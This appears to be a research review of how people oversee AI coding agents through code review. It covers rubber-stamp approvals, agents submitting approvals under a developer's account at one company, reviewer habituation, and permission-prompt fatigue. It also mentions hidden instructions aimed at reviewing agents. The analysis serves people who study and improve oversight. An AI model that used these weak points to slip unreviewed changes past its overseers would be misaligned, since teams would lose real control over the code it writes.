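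These differences may have little to do with how much reviewers trust each agent. Claude Code's pull requests were far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines. Copilot usually takes a task from GitHub and opens a pull request, where developers can tell it what to change. Developers run Codex, Cursor and Claude Code from their own tools, so they can correct the work before a pull request exists. An objection to the missing `return` in the voucher function counts as review if a developer makes it on GitHub, but it doesn't appear in the pull request if they make it during a Codex session. The review records are also patchy, covering 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of Codex's.

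More recorded review was not associated with fewer reversals. Within 90 days of merging, projects reverted (undid) 12.5% of Copilot's pull requests, 11.5% of people's and 6.1% of Codex's. The reviews of Copilot's code may still have helped, because the agents did different tasks and reviewers may have commented more on code that was more likely to fail.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests under the same maintainers and found that someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. Maintainers merged nearly all the approved pull requests (95% of agents' and 96% of people's). The lower approval rate for agents isn't evidence that reviewers read their code more closely, since a maintainer can reject or ignore a pull request at a glance.

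### Scrutiny of security changes

Reviewers might be expected to look harder when a mistake could let in an attacker. Siddiq and colleagues searched AIDev's subset for security terms and checked the results by hand, which left 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents. They compared the closed ones with the agents' other closed work:

| | Security-related | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Share merged | 61.5% | 77.3% |
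| Median time to closure | 3.9 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Average comments | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Average formal reviews | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The drop in acceptance for security changes was 15.8 percentage points for agents and 4.3 for people, whose rate fell from 83.5% to 79.2%. Siddiq and colleagues conclude from this difference that reviewers are especially strict with agents' security work.

The mix of agents probably explains most of that contrast. Codex had by far the highest merge rate, and it wrote about two-thirds of the whole subset but only about a fifth of the security changes. Within each agent, the gap in merge rates was much smaller. The merge rate for security changes was 5.9 points lower than for other work for Copilot and 3.7 points lower for Devin, but slightly higher for Cursor and Codex. Claude Code had a gap of 15 points but only about 67 security changes. Weighted by each agent's number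 of security changes, the gaps average about 4 points, which is close to the gap for people.

The finding that security changes took longer to close is more reliable, because it held for all five agents. Devin's security changes took a median of 23.8 hours, compared with 7.7 hours for its other changes. For Codex, the medians were about four minutes and one minute. Security changes also tended to be larger, which accounts for part of the difference.

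The extra comments are weaker evidence of human attention because Siddiq and colleagues counted all comments, and AI reviewers write most comments on agents' pull requests. Reviewers may well look more closely at security changes, but these figures can't show by how much, or whether reviewers find more flaws.

### When an agent submits the approval

None of these measures can distinguish a person's approval from one that an agent submits through that person's account, as happened at Bashi AI. Manji could count such approvals by matching GitHub's records with the company's saved transcripts of its Claude Code sessions.

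The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a firm protects its customers' data. A change could enter the main branch only if it passed tests and had an approval from an account other than the one that opened the pull request. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into that branch, excluding automatic updates of third-party software, met this rule. In 71 of them (27%), an agent session had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. An agent also wrote all or part of at least 57 of those 71 changes.

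The team had intended the process to work this way. One session examined the engineers' pull requests and submitted the approvals, usually with a script that first checked that the tests had passed. Nobody recorded which of these decisions were Manji's own, so the 71 cases can't be counted as 71 missing human reviews.

An engineer approved each of the other 192 merges, but AI was also involved in some of those reviews. One engineer's review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests, the two engineers rated their agreement 3 and 4 out of 5.

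Even a detailed written review may not show that a person read the code. On 14 October an engineer approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a review of 459 to 870 characters. Together the pull requests changed 1,325 lines, or more than 130 per minute. The engineer could have read all the changes before approving any, and an agent may have drafted the reviews, so neither the approval speed nor the written reviews can establish whether the engineer read the code.

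Larger studies that rely on account names can't detect when an agent merges a pull request under a developer's name. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung, 2026) examined 29,585 agent pull requests and found that humans kept almost all of the final authority to merge. GitHub's records would support the same conclusion about Bashi AI, even though agent sessions or their scripts did most of the merges there under Manji's name. Agents in public repositories more often have their own accounts, but Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually work through a developer's account.

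Manji proposes giving agents separate accounts and requiring approval from a person on a fixed list. The team had not yet tried this. These rules would stop an agent's approval from passing as a person's, as long as agents can't use the listed accounts, but a person could still approve a change without reading it.

### Signs of a rubber-stamp approval

A team that wants to find rubber-stamp approvals can look for several signs, each of which makes its own errors:

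| Sign | When it is a false alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum reading rate is far above any plausible pace | The reviewer read the code earlier, or a tool generated most of it | Unread changes approved after a delay |
| One account approves several changes within minutes | The reviewer read them all first | Unread approvals spread over the day |
| A reviewer approves many changes without a question or objection | The changes were sound, or the discussion took place elsewhere | Reviewers who add a token comment |
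| The review could apply to any change | The reviewer read closely but writes little | Specific comments that an agent drafted |
| A session or script submitted the approval | A person made the decision and the agent passed it on | People who click "Approve" without reading |
| Only the developer who directed the agent took part | That developer checked the code carefully | Colleagues who approve without reading |

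The reading rate is the most informative of these signs, because a high enough rate rules out a full reading after the pull request opened. A lack of comments is much weaker evidence, especially if most of the changes are sound. The signs are more convincing in combination. For example, a colleague who had no part in the agent's session and approves 600 lines of new payment code after four minutes without a comment probably did not review it closely.

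If 20 of a team's 100 approvals were rubber stamps, and a combination of signs flagged 10 of them along with 8 of the 80 genuine reviews, then 8 of the 18 flagged approvals would be genuine and half of the rubber stamps would be missed. Using the signs to grade reviewers would therefore be unfair. Reviewers could also easily avoid being flagged by waiting an hour before approving or having an agent write some comments.

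The signs are more useful for choosing which approvals to ask about. Soon after an approval, someone could ask the reviewer what they read, what they left to the tests, and one thing about the change itself, such as what happens when a customer enters an expired voucher. The team should also ask about a few randomly chosen approvals with no warning signs, because otherwise it can't estimate how many rubber-stamped approvals show none.

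## How the size of a change affects its review

A reviewer who takes an hour to review a 600-line pull request may still read the last hundred lines less closely than the first hundred. A coding agent can produce 600 lines almost as easily as 60, so teams that use agents may have this problem more often.

### Why a longer diff should get a thinner reading

Reviewers have limited time. In 30 minutes, a reviewer can spend 30 seconds on each line of a 60-line change but only three seconds on each line of a 600-line change.

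A larger change also tends to touch more files, and code in one file may depend on code in another. Three files make three pairs, ten make 45 and thirty make 435. The files in most pairs are unrelated, but the reviewer has to work out which ones are related, and can hold only a little in working memory (the short-term store that people use during a task). *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers' working memory capacity was linked to how well they found defects spread across separate places in the code, but only weakly to how well they found other defects.

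Tiredness should affect the review of some files more than others. GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. People tend to pay less attention to later items in a sequence, which psychologists call attention decrement. Reviewers may therefore read a file less carefully because its name comes late in the alphabet.

### The Cisco figures

Developers often quote limits for a code review of 200 to 400 lines, 300 to 500 lines an hour, and 60 to 90 minutes in total. These come from a ten-month study at Cisco that ended in May 2006, in which 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product before it was added to the shared code. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. SmartBear, which made the review tool, analysed the data and summarised them in CMCrossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*.

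The main measure was defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. Density was often several times the average in reviews of under 200 lines and much lower in larger ones. It was also below average in 87% of cases when reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, according to a chapter of SmartBear's book that Conley quotes in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*.

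These results are weaker than their fame suggests. SmartBear did not consider the tool's defect records reliable, so it counted defects by reading the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. Reviewers had found no defects in 61% of them, which leaves about 117 reviews with any. SmartBear counted as a defect any code change that wouldn't have happened without the review, which could include a better variable name. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, and larger changes may have had fewer per line to begin with.

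Small changes can also have high defect densities simply because they have few lines. One defect in a 20-line change is 50 per 1,000 lines, while a 250-line change would need 13 defects to exceed that rate.

The findings don't quite fit together. Reviewers found about 15 defects an hour whatever the size of the change, and their reading speed had no clear relation to size. Defects per line equals defects per hour divided by lines per hour, so if both findings hold, defects per line shouldn't depend on size. Conley noticed that the steady hourly rate seemed at odds with the advice to keep reviews small. Some of the smallest reviews had unusually high hourly rates, which may explain part of the conflict.

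SmartBear also uses the Cisco study to promote its review tool. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and reading slowly in short sessions is sensible advice. But the data don't establish that review starts to fail at 200 or 400 lines, and they come from reviews of code that people wrote 20 years ago. People still apply the figures to AI-written code. In *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, for example, Brodzinski reports that the share of big and large pull requests rose from 13% to 33%, and cites the Cisco limit to argue that reviews must have become less thorough.

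### Faults in the first file and the last

An experiment by Fregnan and colleagues provides better evidence, because the researchers varied only the order of the files. They asked 106 people to review a Java change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, without telling them that two files contained planted defects. Because of one defect, some customers did not get a discount described in the code's comments. The other defect doubled the cost of shipping to Britain because the code lacked a `break`, an instruction that ends one case in a list of cases. The researchers put the discount file first and the shipping file last for some participants, and swapped the two for the rest.

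| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount condition | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount defect was statistically significant (p = 0.011), but the difference for the missing `break` could easily be chance (p = 0.35). People often quote the first result as 64%, which is the drop in the odds of finding the defect (people who found it divided by people who didn't). The share of people who found it fell by about two-fifths. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) quotes the 64% as if it applied to bugs in general, but it applies only to the discount defect.

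Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters of them thought a defect's position had not affected whether they found it. The change was under 300 lines, so position can matter even in a review that meets the Cisco limits. The experiment didn't test whether position matters more in a change of 30 files.

Records from real projects show a similar pattern. In 219,476 pull requests to Java projects, Fregnan and colleagues found that files appearing later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of lines changed and for test files, which tend to come last. Rahman, Codabux and Roy looked for bugs reviewers had missed in 330,343 pull requests. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it also fixed a bug in it. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first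 position had hidden bugs, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position.

That measure is crude, since it relies on words such as "fix" in commit messages and counts more than half of all files as buggy. The overall link with position was also very weak, perhaps partly because many reviewers choose their own order for reading files. Rahman, Codabux and Roy cite a study by Bouraffa and colleagues in which 44.6% of reviewers did not follow alphabetical order, often because they started with the largest diffs or the tests.

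### Whether agents make larger changes

Agarwal and colleagues cite some studies that found agents' pull requests to be larger than people's and others that found them to be smaller and more focused, often using the same dataset, AIDev.

The mix of agents in a sample could by itself reverse the result. Claude Code's median pull request in AIDev is about eight times the size of Codex's, so agents' pull requests will look much smaller in a sample dominated by Codex than in one dominated by Claude Code.

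The choice between median and mean matters too, because agents' changes vary more in size. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared pull requests meant to make programs faster and found similar median sizes for agents and people, but more extreme outliers among the agents' changes. For example, if an agent makes changes of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 2,000 lines, and a person makes changes of 30, 40, 50, 80 and 200 lines, the agent's median is smaller (40 lines against 50), but its mean is more than five times as large (430 against 80).

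Some studies measure commits instead of pull requests. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that AI-assisted commits added a median of 31 lines, compared with 11 for human commits, and that a quarter of the AI-assisted commits added at least 114 lines. A person may split the same work into more commits, though, so the difference in size between whole pull requests could be smaller.

Companies that sell data on software teams report that pull requests have grown. According to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, the median pull request nearly doubled in size as AI's share of the code rose to about 52%. Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* reports an 18% increase in size for AI-assisted pull requests. These figures cover private companies, which AIDev does not, but they mix agents' work with code that people wrote with some AI help.

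### Why comments per line fall with size

A low rate of comments per line can look like neglect, but the rate falls as changes grow even if the reviewer always makes the same number of comments. Suppose the colleague at the shop leaves three comments on every pull request:

| Changed lines | Comments | Comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 60 |
| 200 | 3 | 15 |
| 600 | 3 | 5 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 2 |

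The rate drops to a thirtieth of its original level. For the largest change, it would be 2 whether the colleague read every line or stopped reading after the third comment.

Differences in size can distort comparisons between agents and people. If agents' pull requests average 300 lines and people's average 100, and each gets two comments, agents' code gets about 7 comments per 1,000 lines and people's gets 20. This could explain part of the gap in comment rates that Agarwal and colleagues found. They also found that agents' pull requests were more likely to have no comments, which this arithmetic can't explain.

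Counting comments per file creates a similar problem. Rahman, Codabux and Roy found that each extra file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, which they attribute to diluted attention. But the odds would also fall if larger changes received the same number of comments as smaller ones. If three comments land on files at random, a given file has a 70% chance of getting at least one in a three-file change and a 27% chance in a ten-file change.

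Comparing pull requests of similar size would remove most of this distortion. Researchers could also assess how useful the comments are. A 2015 study by Bosu and colleagues, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found that the share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files. A fixed number of comments per change wouldn't lower that share, so the finding is better evidence of less thorough review, though the study covered only changes written by people.

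### Review effort and acceptance

The size of a pull request only weakly predicts how much work its review will take. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained models on AIDev data, using only what was known when each pull request opened. The number of lines and files changed was more useful for predicting review effort than acceptance. Even with every other feature included, the models explained only 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. The rest presumably depends on factors such as how busy the reviewers are and how the project works.

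The lengths of the description and title predicted acceptance better than most measures of size did, but no feature improved the predictions much. Projects merged 91.8% of the pull requests, so a model that always predicted a merge would be right 91.8% of the time. The best trained model was right 92.0% of the time. Pansuriya and colleagues also found that agents' pull requests had slightly more discussion and longer merge times than people's. Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite in their own sample.

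*Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study by Destefanis and colleagues in which larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent examined. Factors other than stricter review could explain this. Large changes often involve harder tasks, and *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that agents' larger pull requests were more prone to merge conflicts, which occur when two changes edit the same code in incompatible ways.

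A review can also require more reading than the number of changed lines suggests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many such references. The odds that a comment named outside code were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository. If 5% of comments did so in a project with 100 files, about 6.6% would in one with 1,000. A 13-line voucher function might therefore take longer to review in a large codebase than in a small one.

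### Splitting an agent's work into smaller changes

A team could ask its agent to deliver six pull requests of 100 lines instead of one of 600. Reviewers could read each one in a short session and take breaks between them. Fewer files would be near the end of a long list. If one part was wrong, the reviewer could reject it and merge the others, provided they didn't depend on it. Smaller changes should also cause fewer merge conflicts.

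But the team still has 600 lines to read, and no one has to take the breaks. The engineer at Bashi AI who approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes was reviewing changes that averaged only 166 lines.

Splitting a change can also hide a fault in how its parts work together. Suppose one pull request adds the voucher function and another adds the checkout page that calls it. Each reviewer assumes that the other pull request rejects expired vouchers. Both pull requests look reasonable alone, but neither makes the check, so customers can still get the discount with an expired voucher.

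In data from Rahman, Codabux and Roy, pull requests of two or three files had hidden-bug rates above 60%, compared with 35.1% for those of ten files and more than 59% for those of 20 or more. The researchers suspect that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Small pull requests may also be more common in code that is already fault-prone and needs frequent fixes. The researchers advise teams to keep related code together, but they don't recommend aiming for ten files. They call how best to split a change an open problem.

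Teams can instead keep a large change whole and add notes to guide the reviewer. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, developers had annotated their changes beforehand, and reviewers found almost no defects in those changes. According to CMCrossroads, SmartBear's explanation was that developers caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and saw many reviewers arguing with the notes or looking beyond them. But Conley suspected that the notes had made reviewers less critical. An agent's notes would be less reassuring than a person's, because an agent can write them without rechecking its code.

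None of the studies described here compared reviews of the same agent-written change submitted whole and in pieces, so the case for splitting agents' work rests on indirect evidence. A direct test would give one group of reviewers the whole change and another group the pieces, allow both the same total time, and count how many deliberately planted defects each group found. Some defects should lie within a single piece and others should be visible only to someone who compares two pieces, because splitting might help reviewers find more of the first kind but make them miss more of the second.

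## How reviewers change with experience of an agent

A reviewer who has approved 20 of an agent's changes without finding a fault will probably read the next one less closely. This is sensible if the agent is reliable, but a mistake if the reviewer missed faults in those 20 changes. Records of reviewers' behaviour over time show that many approve more as they go on, but it is much harder to tell from the records whether the increase is justified.

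### Rising approvals among repeat reviewers

The main evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate*, a June 2026 paper by Haoran Yu and colleagues. They used AIDev to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests between January and July 2025, and who submitted 11,429 reviews in total, a median of 17 each. They compared the early and late halves of each person's reviews, and also sorted the reviews into tenths by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

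| Measure | Comparison | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | Halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved the change | First and last tenths | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | First and last tenths | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments (attached to a line of the diff) per review | First and last tenths | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median review latency | Halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

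The two approval comparisons show the same trend. When a rate rises steadily, the difference between the first and last tenths is nearly twice the difference between the two halves.

The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between reviewers. Of these reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% less approving, and 20% didn't change.

The researchers considered three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that the agents deserved more trust, been overloaded, or become habituated and looked less carefully. They favour habituation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They attribute the longer latency to a growing queue and suggest that reviewers spent less time actively inspecting the code, although inspection time wasn't measured.

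### Why more approvals mean fewer comments

The fall in comments is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the paper counts approvals. The approval rate is the share of all reviews that approve, so comment-only reviews count as non-approvals. People are also likely to write comments in these reviews, whereas someone who approves a change often has nothing to add.

Suppose the average number of inline comments stays fixed at 1.3 for a comment-only review, 1.5 for a request for changes and 0.2 for an approval. These averages are invented, but the shares in the next table come from the paper.

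| Type of review | Comments per review (assumed) | Share in first tenth | Share in last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 1.3 | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Request for changes | 1.5 | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Approval | 0.2 | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| **Average comments per review** | | **1.02** | **0.84** |

If reviewers commented as much as before in each type of review, the changing mix of types would still lower the average by 17%. The actual fall was 22%, so the changing mix could account for much of it.

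The same problem affects the researchers' strongest argument, that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). The changing mix of approvals and comment-only reviews would produce a negative correlation even if nobody read less closely. A better test, which the paper doesn't report, would compare early approvals with late approvals, and early comment-only reviews with late ones.

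Excluding comment-only reviews, approvals still rise from 71% to 88% of the rest, so reviewers did become less likely to object formally. But one pull request can receive several reviews, so approval rates rise when changes need fewer rounds. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of one in three, and one who comments once and then approves has a rate of one in two. Fewer rounds could mean that the code is better or that the reviewer asks for less.

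### Whether the reviewers or the agents changed

The researchers checked other explanations. The median size of the pull requests did not fall, so reviewers weren't just getting smaller changes. To separate experience from the passage of time, they fitted a model for each of 343 reviewers that predicted approval from the number of reviews so far and the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for only 46%. This evidence is weak because a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and 17 reviews are too few to separate them well.

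In January 2025, reviewers in the same repositories approved agents' pull requests less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June the approval rate for people's pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents'. This suggests that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. However, the monthly rates cover whole groups of reviewers rather than tracking the same individuals, and too few people had reviewed enough of both kinds of code for a paired comparison.

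Among the four agents that the researchers analysed separately, the rise in approval was clear only for Copilot, at 9.1 percentage points. The rise for Devin was 3.8 points, which could be chance. Approval of Codex and Cursor hardly changed, though few people had reviewed either repeatedly. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts. The researchers think this suggests that the reviewers changed, since an improvement in one agent would not raise approval of the others. But all the agents received updates during 2025, and if they all improved, the results would be much the same.

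Experienced reviewers are right to approve more of an agent's code if it contains fewer faults, but the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of its quality. They could have checked whether projects later reverted or repaired more of the changes that experienced reviewers had approved. That would still miss faults nobody had discovered, but it would test the most important claim, that the extra approvals were justified.

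### No decline in the wording of comments

Reviewers who have stopped paying attention might write shorter and vaguer comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested this in September on 10,104 inline comments by the same 400 reviewers. It measured the variety of words in each comment, how predictable the words were, how often the comment named specific code such as a function or file, and whether it asked a question or called for action.

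None of these measures declined significantly with experience. The average comment was 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. The 28% fall in words per review that the earlier paper reported must therefore have come mostly from fewer comments, not shorter ones.

This is evidence against the idea that reviewers gradually start writing "looks good" on everything, but it doesn't show that they kept reading as closely. A reviewer who skims half the diff may comment on fewer problems but describe each one just as well. The comments were also short from the start, with a median of 11 words, so a decline would be hard to detect with these measures.

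Yu and colleagues did find a subtler change when they used a language model to represent the meaning of each comment as a list of numbers. A reviewer's early and late comments differed more than two random selections of that person's comments did. The researchers interpret this as a drift in personal style, in a different direction for each reviewer. It could also reflect changes in what people were reviewing, since work on a login page in spring will attract different comments from work on a payment system in summer.

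The researchers expected the wording of comments to deteriorate before approvals rose, which would have given teams an early warning. They found no good evidence of this, and changes in approval tended to come before changes in how specifically comments referred to code. They also trained a classifier to tell from a reviewer's comments whether they came from the later half of that person's sequence. Its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.74, but always guessing "later" would have scored 0.71, so the classifier would be of little use for identifying reviewers who had become careless.

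### More changes reviewed, perhaps less closely

Agarwal and colleagues found a trend that seems to point the other way. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-authored pull requests in their sample had received no human review. By February 2026 this had fallen to roughly 12%, close to the rate for people's pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. (These figures pool all the pull requests in each month. The 34.5% in their comparison of who took part in reviews is an average across projects over the whole period.)

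Among repositories with agent-authored pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review also fell, from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours. Agarwal and colleagues describe projects as willing at first to merge agents' work unchecked, but later reviewing it much as they review people's work.

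This result is compatible with what *Habituation at the Gate* found, although Agarwal and colleagues present the two as opposites and ask whether human oversight is growing or eroding. They counted how many merged pull requests got any review, while *Habituation at the Gate* looked only at reviews that took place, so a pull request that nobody reviewed could not affect its figures.

For example, suppose a project merges 100 agent-authored pull requests a month. At first people review 50 of them and leave an average of two comments on each. Later they review 88 and leave an average of 1.5. The share with no review has fallen from 50% to 12% and total comments have risen from 100 to 132, but the average review has fewer comments.

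Wider coverage could cause some of the apparent habituation. If reviewers begin to look at routine changes that they would previously have merged unread, more of what they see will be sound, so they will approve more often and comment less without having become less careful about any particular kind of change. Nobody has tested this. It could explain only part of the result, because the periods in which the two studies observed agents overlap by less than three months, from May to July 2025. Agarwal and colleagues also studied whole projects, where new reviewers may replace old ones, so their trend can't show how any individual changed.

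Review by someone other than the developer who invoked the agent grew only modestly. Much of the increase in review coverage therefore seems to come from developers leaving some sign on GitHub that they had looked at their own agent's changes.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Developers also change how they supervise an agent as it works, before any pull request exists. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

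Anthropic interprets this as a change of method: new users approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the online shop example, a new user would approve the command that opens the pricing file, then the edit, then the test run. An experienced user would watch the agent do all three and stop it if it began to edit the wrong file.

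If this is right, a count of approvals will make experienced users look more careless than they are. But an interruption doesn't always show close attention to the code. In 32% of the interruptions Anthropic analysed, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without reading any code.

The difference between new and experienced users may also have other causes. Claude Code then asked for approval by default, so some people may have taken a while to find the setting they preferred. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more intervention. The figures cover people who had signed up within the previous five months, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, and people who found it unreliable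 may have stopped using it well before 750 sessions.

A later experiment provides clearer evidence that repeated approval can make people less watchful. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

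Here the researchers knew the right answer, unlike those in the pull request studies. An improvement in the agent can't explain the decline, because the command was dangerous whenever it appeared. But the testers had little reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs, and those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who didn't. They were also judging a command rather than reviewing code.

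Anthropic used the results to justify making automatic approval the default. Its classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but Willison points out that it would have let the other 11% through. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they may save their attention for decisions where they have something to contribute.

### What 20 clean reviews prove

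Whether a reviewer's growing trust is reasonable depends on how much evidence a good record provides. Suppose a reviewer at the online shop thinks that either 5% or 25% of an agent's changes contain a fault, and has found no fault in 20 reviews. The larger the share of faults the reviewer would have caught, the more strongly this record favours the lower rate.

A review finds a fault only if the change contains one and the reviewer notices it. If *f* is the fault rate and *d* is the share of faults that the reviewer catches, the chance of finding nothing in one review is 1 − *f* × *d*. The chance of finding nothing in 20 reviews is that number multiplied by itself 20 times, assuming that the reviews are independent and the rates stay the same:

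```
Reviewer catches 80% of faults
  if 5% of changes are faulty:    (1 - 0.05 × 0.8)^20 = 0.96^20 = 0.442
  if 25% of changes are faulty:   (1 - 0.25 × 0.8)^20 = 0.80^20 = 0.0115
  ratio: about 38 to 1

Reviewer catches 20% of faults
  if 5% of changes are faulty:    (1 - 0.05 × 0.2)^20 = 0.99^20 = 0.818
  if 25% of changes are faulty:   (1 - 0.25 × 0.2)^20 = 0.95^20 = 0.358
  ratio: about 2.3 to 1
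```

By Bayes' rule, a reviewer should multiply their earlier odds by this ratio. If both reviewers began by thinking the two fault rates equally likely, the careful one should now be about 97% sure of the lower rate, and the careless one only about 70% sure.

A careless reviewer can easily find no faults in a bad agent's work. If a quarter of the agent's changes are faulty, 20 changes will contain five faults on average, and a reviewer who catches 20% of faults will find only one of them. More than a third of such reviewers will find none. If they believe they catch 80%, they will take this as strong evidence that the agent is reliable.

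Trust in an agent can therefore grow faster than the evidence for it. A reviewer may begin carefully, find nothing, and reasonably relax. But once they catch only 20% of faults, they learn very little from each further clean review, and would need about 88 of them to learn as much as they did from the first 20 careful ones. A reviewer who approves code without reading it learns nothing from doing so.

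Reviewers can still learn about an agent from other sources, such as customers' complaints or independent tests. They also need to know whether the agent is still the same, because a good record with one model is weaker evidence about the model that replaces it.

### When less scrutiny is rational

A reviewer who is right about the fault rate still has to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a close review takes 30 minutes and catches 80% of faults, and a fault that reaches customers takes ten hours to fix. If 25% of changes are faulty, each review saves an average of two hours of repair work (0.25 × 0.8 × 10). If only 5% are faulty, it saves 24 minutes, which is less than the 30 minutes it takes, so the reviewer should read these changes less closely. For payment code, where a fault might take 100 hours to fix, a review would still save an average of four hours at the 5% fault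 rate.

Well-founded trust is a good reason to inspect less, so a drop in effort can't by itself distinguish rational trust from habituation. This undermines part of the argument in *Habituation at the Gate*, which says that reviewers who were only adjusting their trust would approve more but inspect just as deeply.

A better way to tell a sensible response from habituation is to see where review effort drops. Reviewers who are responding sensibly should stay careful with risky code and become more careful after a serious failure or a major change to the agent. Habituated reviewers would probably relax on both risky and routine changes. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, projects were much more likely to skip review of an agent's tests than of its bug fixes, which looks like a judgement about risk. The testers who approved dangerous commands look more like habituated reviewers.

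### The argument for ending routine human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that teams should stop requiring a person to review most changes. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, bases the argument on earlier research rather than a new experiment.

The first argument is that agents can now do the work of review. They can look for defects, enforce a project's style and explain a change to the team, using the whole file, its history and the tests. The second is that having agents write code and people approve it is unworkable, because agents produce changes faster than people can check them. Reviewers must either delay changes or approve them without checking them properly. The third is that human review takes as much time as ever (Monperrus cites an estimate of 10% to 15% of developers' time at large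 organisations) but catches fewer additional faults as agents improve.

Monperrus therefore proposes that an independent agent check each change. People would step in when that agent was uncertain, and would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

The argument that human review takes too much time has some force, since a person's review of a routine change may not be worth half an hour if an agent's review has already caught most of the faults. The claim that human review provides no real assurance is much weaker. Monperrus supports it with a 2015 paper, which predates coding agents. Human review was imperfect but useful in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, where people who knew they were looking for faults found two-thirds of those in code they had never seen.

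Agents make mistakes as reviewers too. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models judging whether code met its requirements could criticise correct code, and that asking them to explain their decisions and propose fixes could make this worse. Someone then has to spend time on the false alarms, or another agent may change code that was right. Newer models may do better. Monperrus also warns that an agent may overlook the same kinds of fault that it tends to write, and suggests requiring several different models to agree. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Monperrus concedes that there is no complete defence against code containing hidden instructions to the reviewing agent.

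Crosley accepts in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* that agents can replace the person who reads a diff line by line looking for defects, but not the review itself. The two engineers at Bashi AI both told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, which suggests that this part of the review would remain.

Monperrus allows for this by keeping human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. But a team may not recognise those changes in advance. Nothing in the online shop's one-line delivery fix suggested that it would affect foreign orders. An agent without the shop's terms for foreign customers would have had no reason to be uncertain, so it would not have asked for human review. The colleague who read the diff carefully also missed the problem, so giving the agent the terms might have helped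 more than adding a second human reviewer.

Review also keeps people familiar with the code. Monperrus expects agents to supply explanations whenever someone needs them, but accepts that teams may lose the informal conversations through which they share knowledge, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to compensate. The practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed see a more serious danger, which is that people who review less will understand less of the code and get less practice, making their later reviews worse. This is a plausible way for a team to lose the ability to check its agents, but nobody has tested it yet.

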